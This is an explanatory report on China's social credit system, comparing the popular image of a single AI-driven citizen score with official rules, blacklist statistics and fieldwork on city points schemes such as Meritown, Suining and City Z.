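# China's social credit system, its popular image, and threat models of AI-enabled control

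## What the social credit system is, and what it is said to be

"Social credit system" is the Chinese government's umbrella name for many separate schemes that record how "trustworthy" people, firms and public bodies are, and reward or punish them for it. Trustworthiness mostly means obeying the law and paying debts. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the main plan for the system in 2014. Many people outside China believe that, under this system, the state uses artificial intelligence to give every Chinese citizen a single score that determines what they may do.

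That belief (the "popular account") still circulates. Nesterenko (2026), in *Китай, де за вами стежать навіть сміттєві баки* ("China, where even the rubbish bins watch you"), gave a full version of it in September for the Ukrainian television channel 2+2. In her telling, data from AI street cameras, bank transactions and online behaviour go into one giant database, which rates everyone around the clock. Citizens gain points by giving blood, volunteering and showing loyalty to the authorities. They lose points by crossing on a red light, playing video games for too long, running up debts or posting a careless comment. People with low ratings cannot buy tickets for fast trains or flights, and good schools may turn away their children.

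American politicians have given similar descriptions. Creemers (2020), in *Social Credit And Digital Governance*, quotes a February 2020 speech at Harvard by Samantha Power, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Power described a score, still under development, that would draw on citizens' movements, purchases, posts and religion, and on their relatives' and friends' records. It could affect their jobs, their travel and whether the police pre-emptively picked them up for questioning. In October 2018 Mike Pence, then vice-president, described "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". Horsley opens her discussion in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* with this line.

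The versions differ in their details, but it is possible to pull five claims out of them and check each one.

1. The system covers everyone. This could mean that any adult might end up in it, or that every adult already has a rating. The rules bear on the weaker reading. The stronger one needs a count of the people on file.
2. It yields one number. A national score would leave traces: a rule that creates it, an office that computes it, people who have looked up their own. A score that counts only in one city, or inside one company's app, is a different thing.
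3. Cameras and online data feed it. Here the thing to find is the list of data sources, and whether it includes street cameras, shopping records and social media posts or only government files such as fines, licences and court rulings.
4. AI sets the penalties. A computer can carry out a penalty that an official has imposed, for instance by refusing to sell a ticket to a certain identity number. The claim goes further: a model weighs the data and picks the penalty, with nobody deciding.
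5. It punishes political dissent. The words fit a rule that names dissent as an offence. They also fit a system that enforces every Chinese law, including the laws that restrict speech, and they fit an official who misuses a list against a critic.

Most retellings combine the five claims, so evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all of them. But one claim can be true without another. A clerk could blacklist a protester using a spreadsheet, which would support the claim about dissent but not the claim about AI. A lender could also use machine learning to score borrowers without considering their politics.

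### Four kinds of scheme

*Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a research brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre on the Chinese economy, sorts the schemes into four types: blacklists for serious legal violations, a government-run system of financial credit reports, commercial scores from technology firms, and city schemes that combine data on behaviour with rewards and punishments. Liu's *Multiple Social Credit Systems in China* also counts four main types, and argues that it is a mistake to treat them as one system because each rests on different assumptions.

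Blacklists are official lists of people or firms marked for penalties. Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who founded the site China Law Translate, explained how they work in China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018). First, a person's or company's acts are linked to a real name and a fixed identity number. This is meant to stop, for example, a food company caught selling unsafe products from closing and registering under a new name. Next, each agency writes the standard for its own list, and often adds an offender only after imposing an administrative punishment. The agencies send their lists to a shared public website, Credit China. Finally, and controversially, other agencies add penalties of their own under agreements between ministries. Daum gives the example of the no-fly list, which can include both a passenger who starts a fight at the boarding gate and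 someone fined for a securities violation unrelated to flying.

Agencies also keep redlists, which mark people and firms for privileges, and intermediate lists, which mark others for closer scrutiny. The best-known blacklist belongs to the courts. It names judgment defaulters, people who refuse to obey a court order, usually to pay a debt, even though the court has found them able to. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by the Berlin think tank MERICS, found that most blacklistings in the cities it examined were of judgment defaulters.

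The more familiar financial records are held by the Credit Reference Center, which the People's Bank of China, the central bank, has run since 2006. Cheung and Chen's *From Datafication to Data State* (2021) describes how the centre collects loan and payment data on individuals and companies and issues credit reports, which also record court defaults, administrative penalties and utility payments. The ordinary report gives lenders data without a score, according to Horsley, though the centre sells scores as a separate product. Cheung and Chen trace its scoring model to 2014 and compare it to FICO, the standard American credit score.

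Sesame Credit is the main example of a commercial score. Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched it in 2015 as a mixture of credit score and loyalty programme. Customers with high scores get rewards such as easier loans. In the same year the central bank invited eight companies, including Sesame Credit's operator, to seek licences as credit reporting agencies, but Horsley reports that none qualified. In 2018 the bank instead licensed a single new agency, Baihang Credit, with the eight as shareholders. Daum attributes Sesame Credit's failure to scores that predicted repayment poorly, partly because they relied on how much customers spent on the company's own products.

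City scores are points schemes that local governments run for residents. Typically an office publishes a catalogue of acts and the points each one adds or removes; in the city that SCCEI's researchers call "Meritown", every adult starts with 1,000. SCCEI counts 19 such schemes among about 330 cities. Higher numbers often measure something else. MERICS mentions 43 pilot cities and 28 "model cities", but the central government chose these places to try out social credit in general, and the model cities relied mainly on blacklists and redlists. A city may also have a score that is not part of its social credit law. Daum points to Shanghai, where a voluntary app gave residents a score, but the city's social credit regulation mentioned neither the score nor the app.

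Other specialists categorize the system differently. In *Untrustworthy*, Daum uses three pillars: credit reporting, enforcement through blacklists, and moral education, which includes the city scores. He gives Sesame Credit no category of its own, and Horsley also separates private reward programmes from the government's system. Sesame Credit still belongs in an overview for newcomers because so many people mistake it for the state's own score.

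None of the four parts includes police surveillance. It has its own programmes, such as Golden Shield, a police project that monitors online activity, and Sharp Eyes, a 2015 plan to extend video cameras across public areas. Creemers, who teaches Chinese law and governance at Leiden University, says that surveillance collects new information, while social credit combines information the government already holds. The accuracy of the claim about cameras and online data depends on how well this distinction holds in practice.

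### From credit reports to a draft law

The idea started with business credit. In 1999 the businesswoman Huang Wenyun, after bad experiences with untrustworthy partners, sent Premier Zhu Rongji a report on how American companies manage credit, and Zhu ordered the central bank to act. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences then translated 17 American credit laws. One member, Lin Junyue, whom Chinese media now often call the father of social credit, proposed platforms that would gather data on people and businesses, with rewards and punishments attached. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, took up the term "social credit" in a speech in 2002. Creemers notes that Hangzhou started its own scheme with 69 government departments the same year.

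National guidelines followed in 2007. In 2014 the State Council issued the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*, the document most foreign commentary cites, which is available in English from China Copyright and Media (2014). The State Council set 2020 as the target for finishing the first phase and named government administration, the market, social services and the courts as priorities. Creemers reads the Outline less as a master plan than as an attempt to pull together local projects already under way. MERICS observes that foreign coverage often treated 2020 as the year when one integrated system would start operating.

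On 14 November 2022 the central bank and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, published a draft Social Credit Law for comment. Table.Media (2022) judged much of its wording closer to a policy paper than to a statute. In January 2026 NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed the law as not enacted.

### What *xinyong* means

The "credit" in "social credit" translates *xinyong* (信用), which can mean financial credit but also trust or trustworthiness more broadly. In English, "credit" used of people in a government database suggests a credit score, so readers expect "social credit" to be a score based on behaviour instead of loans.

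Translators have added to the confusion. *Zhengxin* (征信) means credit reporting, the collection of data that a lender might want to see. Horsley notes that English versions often turn the phrase *xinyong zhengxin* into "credit scoring", although Chinese has a separate term for scoring, *xinyong pingfen*. The literal translation of *shixin* (失信), "trust-breaking", sounds like a comment on somebody's character, but on the courts' blacklist the term marks a person who has ignored a judgment.

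A better translation would clear up only part of this, because the Chinese term is itself loose. Cheung and Chen found no definition of "credit" or "social credit" in any of the national policy documents on the system. They trace how the meaning widened. In the early 2000s it concerned whether people repaid loans, and then whether traders kept to contracts. From 2007 it included dishonest business such as counterfeiting and tax evasion, and the 2014 Outline extended it to conduct that harms the public interest, for instance in environmental health or public safety. Alongside this was the moral idea of *chengxin* (诚信), honesty and promise-keeping, which the Communist Party lists among its core values. Shanghai's regulation defines social credit more narrowly, by whether people and organisations meet their contracts and legal duties.

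Officials also disagree about what "credit" means. Liu describes great tension between the central bank and the planning agency over the definition, and Cheung and Chen report that some of the central bank officials who helped design credit reporting have questioned the broad official theory. According to MERICS, one practical result is that local governments can attach the phrase to almost any priority they have. "Credit" here does not mean a score, though an English reader would be right to suspect that the term could cover a great deal.

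### An illustration that carries a lot of weight

Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, call the system a prominent and controversial example of the worldwide move toward algorithmic regulation. Algorithmic governance, the broader term, is the use of data and automated rules or models by authorities to rate, sort or steer people. It need not involve AI or be sinister. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) describes a platform in Anhui province that links government databases to find people with low incomes, so that welfare offices can reach them. The article mainly covers a study by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, who warns that AI and detailed profiles of citizens could turn social rating from a tool for managing risk into one for watching behaviour. Concern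 about the system therefore exists within China as well as abroad, and covers both what the system is and what it could become.

Popular writing often treats the system as a symbol of AI-enabled control in general. In *China's social credit system is actually quite boring*, Brussee recalls years of headlines that made it a "totem" of techno-authoritarianism, and China Law & Policy notes that commentators hold it up as a warning of what could come to the West. Daum objects to this use because an imagined extreme in China makes milder intrusions at home look acceptable by comparison, and because it can draw attention away from Xinjiang, where he sees fears about invasive policing already confirmed.

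Both objections matter for threat models. A threat model is an explicit account of who could do what harm, by what steps, with what means and against what obstacles. For example, a county official might want to stop a resident from travelling to the capital to complain. The harm is the lost journey, and the steps might be to get the resident's name onto a blacklist and let the ticket system refuse the sale. The means are the list and the identity number that every ticket requires. The obstacles include the rules for listing, the other agencies involved and any right of appeal. If the official does not control the list, this route fails, and the model has to include another, perhaps a phone call to the local police. An account that simply replaces the official with "the AI" doesn't show whether the AI controls the list, so readers can't tell whether the route would work.

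Calibration means matching confidence in a claim to the strength of the evidence for it. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain. For social credit, the evidence needed depends on the claim. The text of a regulation is much better evidence of what it contains than a television feature is, but it is weak evidence of how a village committee applies it. Finding that out requires fieldwork in the village.

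## What the rules and official records show

Most people and firms on China's official blacklists were listed for ignoring a court judgment. The courts' list is therefore the best place to see how the system works, from the first official finding to the penalties that other agencies add.

### How a court blacklists a debtor

The process starts when someone loses a lawsuit or arbitration and does not comply with the ruling. The winner asks the court to enforce it, and the court sends the loser an enforcement notice. Under rules that the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, revised in 2017, the notice must warn that refusing to comply can put the loser on the blacklist.

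The court then needs a ground for listing. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, gives six in the 2025 edition of its national list of penalties, which appears in *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的说明* (2025) ("Notes on the National Basic List of Penalties for Untrustworthiness"). The grounds are refusing to obey a judgment despite being able to; obstructing enforcement with forged evidence, violence or threats; evading enforcement through sham lawsuits or hidden assets; breaking the duty to declare assets; breaching an order that limits spending; and abandoning a settlement without good reason. The usual definition of a judgment defaulter, someone who can pay but won't, therefore doesn't fit every case, because a debtor with no money could be listed for failing to declare that.

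The court then publishes the person's name on an online list. The Supreme People's Court launched this list in 2013, according to *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The list also shows partly masked identity card numbers, and the court relies on this exposure to make people pay.

The spending restrictions come from the court, but many other bodies carry them out. The NDRC's list assigns them as follows.

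| What the debtor may not do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|
| Fly | Civil aviation authority |
| Use soft sleepers, any seat on the fastest ("G") trains, or first class and above on other high-speed trains | National railway company |
| Take second-class or better cabins on ships that sell tickets by real name | Transport departments |
| Spend heavily at star-rated hotels, nightclubs or golf courses | Culture and tourism departments, other regulators |
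| Buy property, or build or expensively renovate a home | Natural resources and housing departments |
| Travel for tourism or holidays | Culture and tourism departments, immigration authority |
| Send children to high-fee private schools | Education departments |
| Buy costly insurance investment products | Financial regulator |

If the debtor is a company, the restrictions fall on its legal representative, its head, whoever actually controls it and anyone directly responsible for the unpaid debt. Defaulters also cannot take civil service jobs or run state-owned companies. They can still ride ordinary trains and travel second class on the slower high-speed trains. Popular descriptions of people who cannot buy plane tickets, or whose children cannot attend certain schools, are close to the truth for this group, but the cause is an unpaid court judgment, and the school ban covers only expensive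 private schools.

Under the 2017 rules, a court must delete an entry within three working days after the debtor pays. Entries for obstruction or hidden assets normally last two years, and the court can extend them. Someone who disputes a listing can ask the same court to correct it, then apply to the next higher court.

The restrictions can be evaded. Cao describes a debtor in Jiangsu province, surnamed Gu, who illegally bought air and high-speed rail tickets, made 25 trips abroad and moved money through in-laws' bank cards. A court eventually convicted Gu. In 2025 Chinese courts held 4,461 people criminally liable for refusing to comply with rulings.

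### How many people the lists reach

MERICS has made one of the few attempts to measure the system from official documents. Its researchers built a database of 1,456 documents that national and provincial authorities published between 2003 and 2020, using the Credit China website and the State Council's document collection. They also gathered about 1,000 documents from a selection of cities and compiled local blacklist data for the 28 model cities.

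MERICS counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies in those cities, equal to 0.5 per cent of their combined population of about 140 million. Judgment defaulters made up 70 to 90 per cent of the listings. If each listing is one name, all the other blacklists together held about 70,000 to 210,000 names. Many of the model cities ran well over 20 blacklists and redlists each.

Half a per cent is a small share for a system that supposedly rates everyone, though across the whole country it would be about seven million people. The model cities may not be typical, because as test beds they may have kept fuller lists than other places.

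MERICS cites a 2020 estimate by Trivium, a consultancy, that only 10 to 25 per cent of the entries in various sectoral blacklists reach the central social credit databases. Even the best-standardised databases were less than 90 per cent complete. In one case the researchers found a foreign company's serious offence on one official platform but not on the other platform that should have listed it. Such gaps make it harder for agencies to act together and could mean that 700,000 is an undercount.

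Authorities reported collecting 50 billion pieces of information nationwide, and many model cities claimed over a billion each. But MERICS found that even the model cities produced at most one or two pieces of actual credit data per resident. The rest was often low in quality or unrelated to credit. Some cities just uploaded spreadsheets from time to time, sometimes as images.

Shao Changmao, a deputy head of enforcement at the Supreme People's Court, said in January 2026 that the number of people on the defaulter list had fallen in 2025 for the second year in a row. Cao's article gives no total. It also switches between the number of people on the list and the number newly added, and similar mistakes have distorted foreign reports of the totals.

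### How city scores lost their penalties

Personal scores had some support from the central government. According to Brussee's *China's social credit score*, in late 2016 the State Council formally proposed exploring a way to score personal integrity. Some cities had started earlier. Suining reportedly took points off for petitioning the government and for online comments, and Rongcheng for littering or jaywalking. Suzhou planned penalties for people who missed reservations or cheated in online games.

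These pilots look a lot like the popular account, on a city scale. Critics in China, including official media, objected that scores unlawfully restricted people's legal rights or tracked behaviour unrelated to credit.

In 2019 the central authorities formally clarified that low scores could not be grounds for penalties, which had to be based on formal legal documents. That July, an NDRC spokesperson said that cities could tie scores to rewards but not to punishments. Brussee reports that Wenzhou, which had made ambitious plans in 2014, switched in 2019 to a scheme that only encouraged good conduct, and that Rongcheng revised its rules in 2021 so that residents had to apply to take part and could only gain from it. Brussee also reports that many other plans never got started.

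Few residents signed up for the schemes that remained. MERICS gives 210,059 activated accounts in Xiamen (about 5 per cent of residents), 60,000 in Wuhu (1.5 per cent) and 1,872,316 in Hangzhou (15 per cent). Fewer residents used their accounts regularly. The scores relied mainly on digitised administrative records, and each city set its own criteria. Weihai officials left out jaywalking, running red lights and parking fees, and Suzhou's plan to work with gaming platforms never went ahead.

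MERICS calls participation "fully voluntary", which is too broad, because every adult in the city SCCEI calls Meritown starts with a score under a catalogue of 389 rules. The take-up figures come from apps that residents had to activate, so they are weak evidence about places where a committee keeps the points.

### What central government has allowed since 2020

The central government also tried to limit the blacklists. Under new State Council guidelines, agencies could call someone severely untrustworthy only for a serious breach of the law that also threatened health and safety, disrupted the market or involved refusing national defence duties. The guidelines standardised how agencies notify people and take them off lists. The share of companies on blacklists fell by 0.21 percentage points between 2018 and 2019, to 1.1 per cent, and MERICS suggests the new guidance may be one reason. If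 so, it must have been the 2019 guidance, because the best-known document dates from December 2020.

In December 2021 the authorities added a national catalogue of the data that agencies may treat as credit information. On paper, the 2025 edition bars public bodies from putting anything outside the catalogue into a credit record unless a law or a central policy document says otherwise, according to the NDRC's *关于《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）》的说明* (2025) ("Notes on the National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information"). The penalty list applies the same principle to punishments. It had 14 kinds of measure in both its 2022 and 2025 editions. The authorities replaced both documents again in April 2026, with 13 categories of data and 14 kinds of penalty, as gmt8press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026) reported. The new editions run for two years.

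The most authoritative recent statement is *关于健全社会信用体系的意见* ("Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System"), a set of 23 policy points dated 21 March 2025 and issued by the General Offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (2025). The document lets local governments and departments rate individuals where conditions permit, but only as a reference for giving rewards, and strictly forbids them to use private information or anything unrelated to credit in the ratings. Any penalty that reduces someone's rights or adds to their duties needs a basis in a law, a national administrative regulation or a local regulation passed by a legislature. The document also calls on courts to be stricter about whom they identify as defaulters, and tells agencies to lift penalties promptly once people have put things right.

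The 2025 penalty list, which the NDRC's covering notice dates to one week before the new opinions, doesn't fully meet their rule on legal authority. For several of the job bans on judgment defaulters, such as the ban on running a state-owned company, the only authority in the list is a policy document from the same two offices, which isn't enough under the opinions.

Local rules can also get around the limits. A city or province with the power to pass regulations can add its own penalties and categories of data, and the NDRC's documents provide for local supplements. Chaoyang's *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026) ("Chaoyang City Social Credit Regulation"), which the Liaoning provincial legislature approved on 29 July 2026, is a recent example of a local regulation. It defines social credit in much the same terms as Shanghai's.

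National lawmakers can strike down local rules that overreach. *2025 Recording & Review Report* (Changhao, 2026) describes how the national legislature's review office rejected a Shanghai rule that denied permanent residence status to applicants with a criminal record, partly because the rule had no basis in national law. Shanghai repealed it in November 2025. The case did not concern social credit, but the argument would apply equally well to a city blacklist. The office received 6,705 requests for review from citizens and organisations in 2025 and publicised 11 cases, so it is hard to know how often such challenges succeed.

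The authorities have kept adding blacklists while tightening the rules. The 2025 opinions call for new ones in the property market, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts. The market regulator's revised blacklist rules, in force since 15 July 2026, tie listing to an earlier and relatively severe administrative penalty, according to Lexis China's *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026). The financial regulator followed with rules that blacklist severe violators for three years from October 2026, according to Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026).

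China still has no national social credit law, although the opinions call for one and a draft has existed since 2022. The NPC Standing Committee, which passes most national legislation, published its *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) ("2026 Legislative Work Plan") on 11 May, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). The plan names 15 bills for further review, 19 for a first review and a longer group of projects in preparation. None is a social credit law. The plan leaves room for additions. NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) lists defence mobilisation among the subjects of the August session, although the plan doesn't include it. A social credit bill could likewise be added at short notice, but lawmakers have not scheduled one.

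### Coverage, scores, cameras and AI

One of the popular account's five claims, that the system covers everyone, is true in the sense that any adult or company could end up on a blacklist. Most people probably also have some kind of file, though that doesn't mean they have a rating. MERICS says the national identity number made it fairly easy to attach credit records to individuals. The 2025 opinions call for such records for people in general, and for closer management of certain occupations, including lawyers, accountants, doctors, teachers and domestic workers.

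The NDRC's catalogue allows credit ratings of people in particular fields, such as tax, transport and construction, and there is a points system for tax advisers. Nothing in the catalogue combines these into a general score for individuals.

For companies, by contrast, the State Council's General Office published a rating plan in March 2026, which *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) reproduces in Chinese and English. Lexis China's *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* (2026) says the aim is to move gradually to a single system that combines government and commercial evaluations. Regulators had already begun to grade companies from A to D. Brussee explains that officials use such ratings to decide how closely to supervise a firm, and that the ratings do not put it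 on a blacklist. He doubts that they measure much, since Alibaba had the top score in Zhejiang province while regulators were investigating it for monopolistic behaviour.

The catalogue is the best evidence on whether the system uses cameras and online data, and it has no category for shopping, social media posts or street camera footage. Its 13 categories include business registrations, court records, licences and fines, professional qualifications, blacklists, broken contracts and awards. These can cover medical students who break a promise to work in the countryside, as well as outstanding young volunteers. Religion, which Samantha Power named in her Harvard speech, appears only in the registration of places of worship and religious colleges.

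Surveillance can still affect the credit record when it leads to an official decision, because the decision enters the record. If a camera records an offence and the police issue a fine, the fine is an administrative penalty and fits the catalogue. MERICS also notes that agencies can use other digital monitoring systems to find rule-breakers, such as video inspection of restaurant kitchens.

There is even less evidence that AI sets the penalties. Courts decide case by case who is a defaulter, and the penalties are fixed in advance for everyone on the list. MERICS found that documents often mentioned databases and information sharing, but that AI and big data analysis remained a "lofty goal". It reported that key decisions were still made offline and that the system relied heavily on spreadsheets and human reports. A 2021 revision of the law on administrative penalties also called for human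 review of evidence that devices collect. The 2025 opinions mention blockchain and big data but not artificial intelligence. However, most of the evidence on actual practice is about five years old, and offices may have automated more since then.

### Blacklists and dissent

The claim about political dissent has the strongest documentary support. One of the roughly forty blacklists in the NDRC's penalty list is for people and organisations that seriously violate a particular clause of the Cybersecurity Law. At the time, this clause banned endangering network security, as well as using the internet to incite subversion of state power, promote separatism or spread false information that disturbs economic or social order. Chinese authorities have long used charges of this kind against critics. A national document therefore provides for blacklisting people for political speech, although, unlike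 in the popular account, this requires neither a score nor AI.

The 2025 opinions go further, calling for credit supervision of livestreamers, independent online publishers and the agencies that manage them. The document doesn't define the offences, so the supervision could serve consumer protection, censorship or both.

Officials have also used the system, or threatened to, against people who were not obviously untrustworthy. In Inner Mongolia in 2020, authorities threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school because of a mandatory Mandarin curriculum. MERICS, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports the threats but does not say whether officials carried them out. In the city of Anqing, authorities blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance taking away a suspected Covid-19 patient.

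During the pandemic, various cities blacklisted people who evaded quarantine, hid their travel history or refused temperature checks, and some blacklisted people for not wearing a mask. Zhengzhou put every hospital assigned to Covid-19 patients on a redlist. Officials also gave debtors a grace period before blacklisting them. Chinese media criticised several of the listings as arbitrary and unrelated to credit.

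These four or five cases, from a country of 1.4 billion people, don't show how common political blacklisting is. They could be rare abuses or the few that journalists noticed. But they do show that officials faced few obstacles. An official who wanted to punish someone could find or stretch a local rule to label that person untrustworthy, and the label brought the penalties.

### What official documents miss

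Rules are a poor guide to how officials use their discretion. Ningbo's environmental blacklist, for example, covers any violation that the environmental department "believes" belongs there. Under that clause, officials could list one of two companies with identical records and not the other, and nobody reading it could predict which. Some public schools have rejected pupils because their parents were on the defaulter list, although the national penalty covers only expensive private schools. Central limits also take time to reach the people who apply them. A district planning office in Chongqing did not forward the March 2025 opinions to its neighbourhood offices until May 2026.

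Ordinary people seem to find the lists hard to follow as well. In a survey by the China Youth Daily newspaper, 83.9 per cent of respondents said they feared being blacklisted without knowing it. The survey did not measure how often this happens, but a right of appeal is of little use to people who don't know they are listed.

All this evidence comes from documents that the authorities chose to publish. MERICS could count 1,456 of them because social credit is a relatively open system that depends on publicity. MERICS describes the police surveillance programmes as more covert and less bound by law. If security agencies kept a secret political rating of citizens, it would not appear in the NDRC's catalogue or on Credit China. The published record is strong evidence against a public national score that decides who can buy a train ticket, because people would need to know their score for it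 to influence their behaviour, and ticket sellers would need instructions. It is much weaker evidence about what the police keep in their own files.

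## What fieldwork found in cities and villages

Residents lose points only after somebody notices an offence, writes it down and reports it. In the places that researchers and reporters visited, that person was often a neighbourhood worker or a villager with a notebook, and many residents had barely heard of the scheme. In some places, they also found scoring systems that penalised people for complaining to the government.

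### Meritown's 389 rules

The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas made the most detailed study of a city score, in a county-level city of about one million people in north-eastern China. They call the city Meritown to hide its identity. According to SCCEI, they worked mainly from the city's 2019 scoring regulation and 45 other local policy documents. They also did fieldwork between 2019 and 2022, in which they observed three communities and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials.

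A local office runs the scheme under the city's Party secretary and its mayor. Every adult starts with 1,000 points, which is an A on an eight-level scale from AAA down to D. The regulation has 124 rules that add points and 265 that remove them. Some data come from bodies such as the traffic police and banks. For everyday conduct, such as how people put out their rubbish, the office relies on reports from the staff of village and residential committees. People with an AAA get perks such as a discount on heating, while people with a D face police monitoring. Residents can appeal online.

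A hypothetical example shows how a resident's score is calculated, using the point values SCCEI published. The resident teaches at a public school, and her record covers the pandemic.

| What she does | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the scheme as an adult | | 1,000 |
| Moonlights as a private tutor | −20 | 980 |
| Goes without a mask | −10 | 970 |
| Joins the city's disease control work | +100 | 1,070 |
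| Volunteers for 300 hours | +50 | 1,120 |
| Abuses a family member | −50 | 1,070 |

The teacher finishes 70 points above where she began, because the points for volunteering exactly offset the penalty for abuse. Drunk driving is one of 71 severe offences that change the letter grade directly, so a conviction would drop a resident from AAA to B whatever her point total. SCCEI doesn't give the thresholds between letters, so it isn't clear whether 1,070 points would lift the teacher above an A.

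The catalogue lists how many points each act adds or deducts, so a clerk could apply it on paper without AI. Some of the values are odd. Ordinary volunteers earn 2 points for every 10 hours, so they need 50 hours to make up for one missing mask.

Liu and Rona-Tas also looked up each rule in two legal databases. About two thirds of the penalties, and 83 per cent of the severe ones, covered conduct that the law already punished. The remaining third, roughly 90 rules, covered matters that the law does not regulate. The city could also change its rewards and penalties faster than a legislature could change the law. It added the mask rule soon after the pandemic began, and it created more rewards for volunteering during a civic campaign.

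The rules treat some groups more harshly than others. Government employees lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to clients, and they must earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion, but they also have more ways to reach an AAA rating. Rural residents do worst. SCCEI reports that they face 28 per cent of penalties and get 6 per cent of reward opportunities, compared with 12 and 48 per cent for urban residents. These must be shares of the rules aimed at particular groups, since most rules apply to everybody.

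The rule counts show what the catalogue allows, but not how often anyone used each rule. Liu's dissertation on the same city, *Governing Everything*, found that offices and committees collected records only from certain groups and for selected purposes, and that officials shaped the data to supply evidence of good government. Liu compares the data to animals in a zoo rather than in the wild. A high average score in Meritown is therefore poor evidence that its residents behave well.

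### Losing a grade for petitioning

Petitioning means taking a grievance to a government office, often a higher one after local officials have failed to deal with it. It is legal, but local officials often try to discourage it. In Meritown, a quarter of the severe offences are political, more than any other type, and 67 per cent of the political offences concern petitioning. If both figures refer to the 71 severe offences, about 12 of the 18 or so political offences concern petitioning.

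Later central rules leave little room for this, because the national catalogue of credit data does not list petitions as a category. But if the police fine a petitioner for causing a disturbance, the fine can still go on the record.

It isn't known whether Meritown dropped its petitioning rules. The fieldwork ended in 2022, and SCCEI mentions no revision. MERICS documented a nationwide move to voluntary schemes, which makes a change in Meritown likely but doesn't confirm one.

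### Suining, where the press fought back

Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, tried something similar a decade earlier. Knight's doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, *Trust is good, control is better* (2025), reconstructs the episode from county documents and Chinese press reports. In 2007 Suining had the lowest output per head of Jiangsu's 52 county-level units. Its leaders partly blamed the residents, whom a book by the county Party committee described as "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious".

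The county began collecting data in January 2010, after a consultation that gathered 5,000 questionnaires. Everyone started with 1,000 points, and 29 listed acts changed the score by 10 to 100 points. People lost 35 points for breaking the one-child policy, 50 for a traffic violation, and 100 for spreading misinformation or libel. An A grade required more than 970 points, so someone with a clean record could lose it by running one red light. The county planned to use the grades in licensing, government tenders and welfare.

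In March, officials published the first results without waiting for the end of the quarter. The tables listed 1,064 good acts and 1,926 bad ones, with the names, addresses and scores of the people involved. They appeared online and on the front page of the county newspaper.

Officials in Suining county were proud enough of the scheme to give interviews to Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper known for its investigations. It published a scathing article, and national media followed. Some critics compared the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that occupying forces issued during the Second Sino-Japanese War. Others pointed out that few residents seemed to have heard of the scheme. The county replied with a 10,000-word defence, which disappeared within days, and by April its officials had stopped giving interviews.

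Knight found that Suining county then reformed its scheme and kept it running, although English-language accounts usually say that it closed. A report by Lewis for Digital Asia Hub, a think tank on internet policy, for example, includes Suining among efforts that had been "tried and scuppered". County officials, by now wary of the press, removed the deductions for a handful of acts and kept secret which ones. Bad publicity in China could therefore force changes, but in this case it also made the scheme harder for outsiders to examine.

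Years later, Suining took part in a credit programme for farmers. The pilot labelled 565 people trustworthy and 38 untrustworthy. Those labelled trustworthy got access to cheap loans, free health checks and discounted haircuts. Knight could not establish whether the other 38 faced any restrictions.

### What Jiangsu spent

Jiangsu built one of the most advanced provincial systems with little money, according to Knight's figures. Between 2009 and 2013 the province set aside 10 million yuan a year (about $1.4 million) to build it, which in 2010 was 0.002 per cent of provincial government spending. The annual budget rose to 17 million yuan in 2014, and a separate fund gave more than 100 million yuan to 112 projects between 2016 and 2020. The city of Suzhou spent about 40 million yuan between 2015 and 2020, and its credit office had 13 full-time staff. The totals probably don't include the time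 officials elsewhere spend entering data.

Even so, by the end of 2020 the province's credit centre held 5.6 billion pieces of information on close to 64 million people, or almost 90 each. It could build these files cheaply because other departments had already collected the data. If MERICS is right that even model cities had only one or two pieces of real credit data per resident, most of these entries would be of little use for judging anybody.

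### Officials who avoided scoring people

Other cities had scores but did as little as possible with them. In *Hobbling Big Brother* (2021), Tsai, Wang and Lin studied a national model city on China's east coast, which they call City Z. Between September and November 2020 they interviewed 23 people there: six officials working on the programme, 11 members of the public, five scholars and a reporter.

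The State Council's 2014 Outline gave local governments few instructions. Officials in City Z could be punished for failing to carry out the plan or for carrying it out in a way that caused trouble. They concentrated on businesses, where they could adapt existing inspections, and made less progress with civil servants. Departments within the city government did not always cooperate. For example, the police refused to upload their data to the shared platform when the statistics bureau was preparing a census.

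The officials were most cautious about the public. One told the researchers that "dividing the people into different levels will definitely cause protests". A public backlash did lead Suzhou to withdraw a new "civilisation code" for residents in September 2020, three days after launching it.

City Z scored every registered adult using 189 indicators. People were meant to start at 550 points, and 650 or more counted as "good". Internal data put 6,892,409 of 6,914,564 people in the "good" band and 462 in the band above. Nearly everyone had apparently gained at least 100 points, yet most of those interviewed did not understand the scores or know that they had one. Tsai and colleagues suspect that officials rigged the numbers to satisfy their superiors. The text of their article has only a handful of convicted criminals below 550, but the table has 13,451 people there. Even the higher figure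 is only about 0.2 per cent of the total.

The researchers concluded that the city had not yet handed out rewards or penalties for personal scores. But a member of its Big Data Commission said that during the pandemic, police entered data about people accused of spreading rumours online, which cut their scores sharply. When one of these people went to a government office, the clerk could see the bad record on screen, and the office might turn down the application. This is one official's account, and the article names nobody who was refused.

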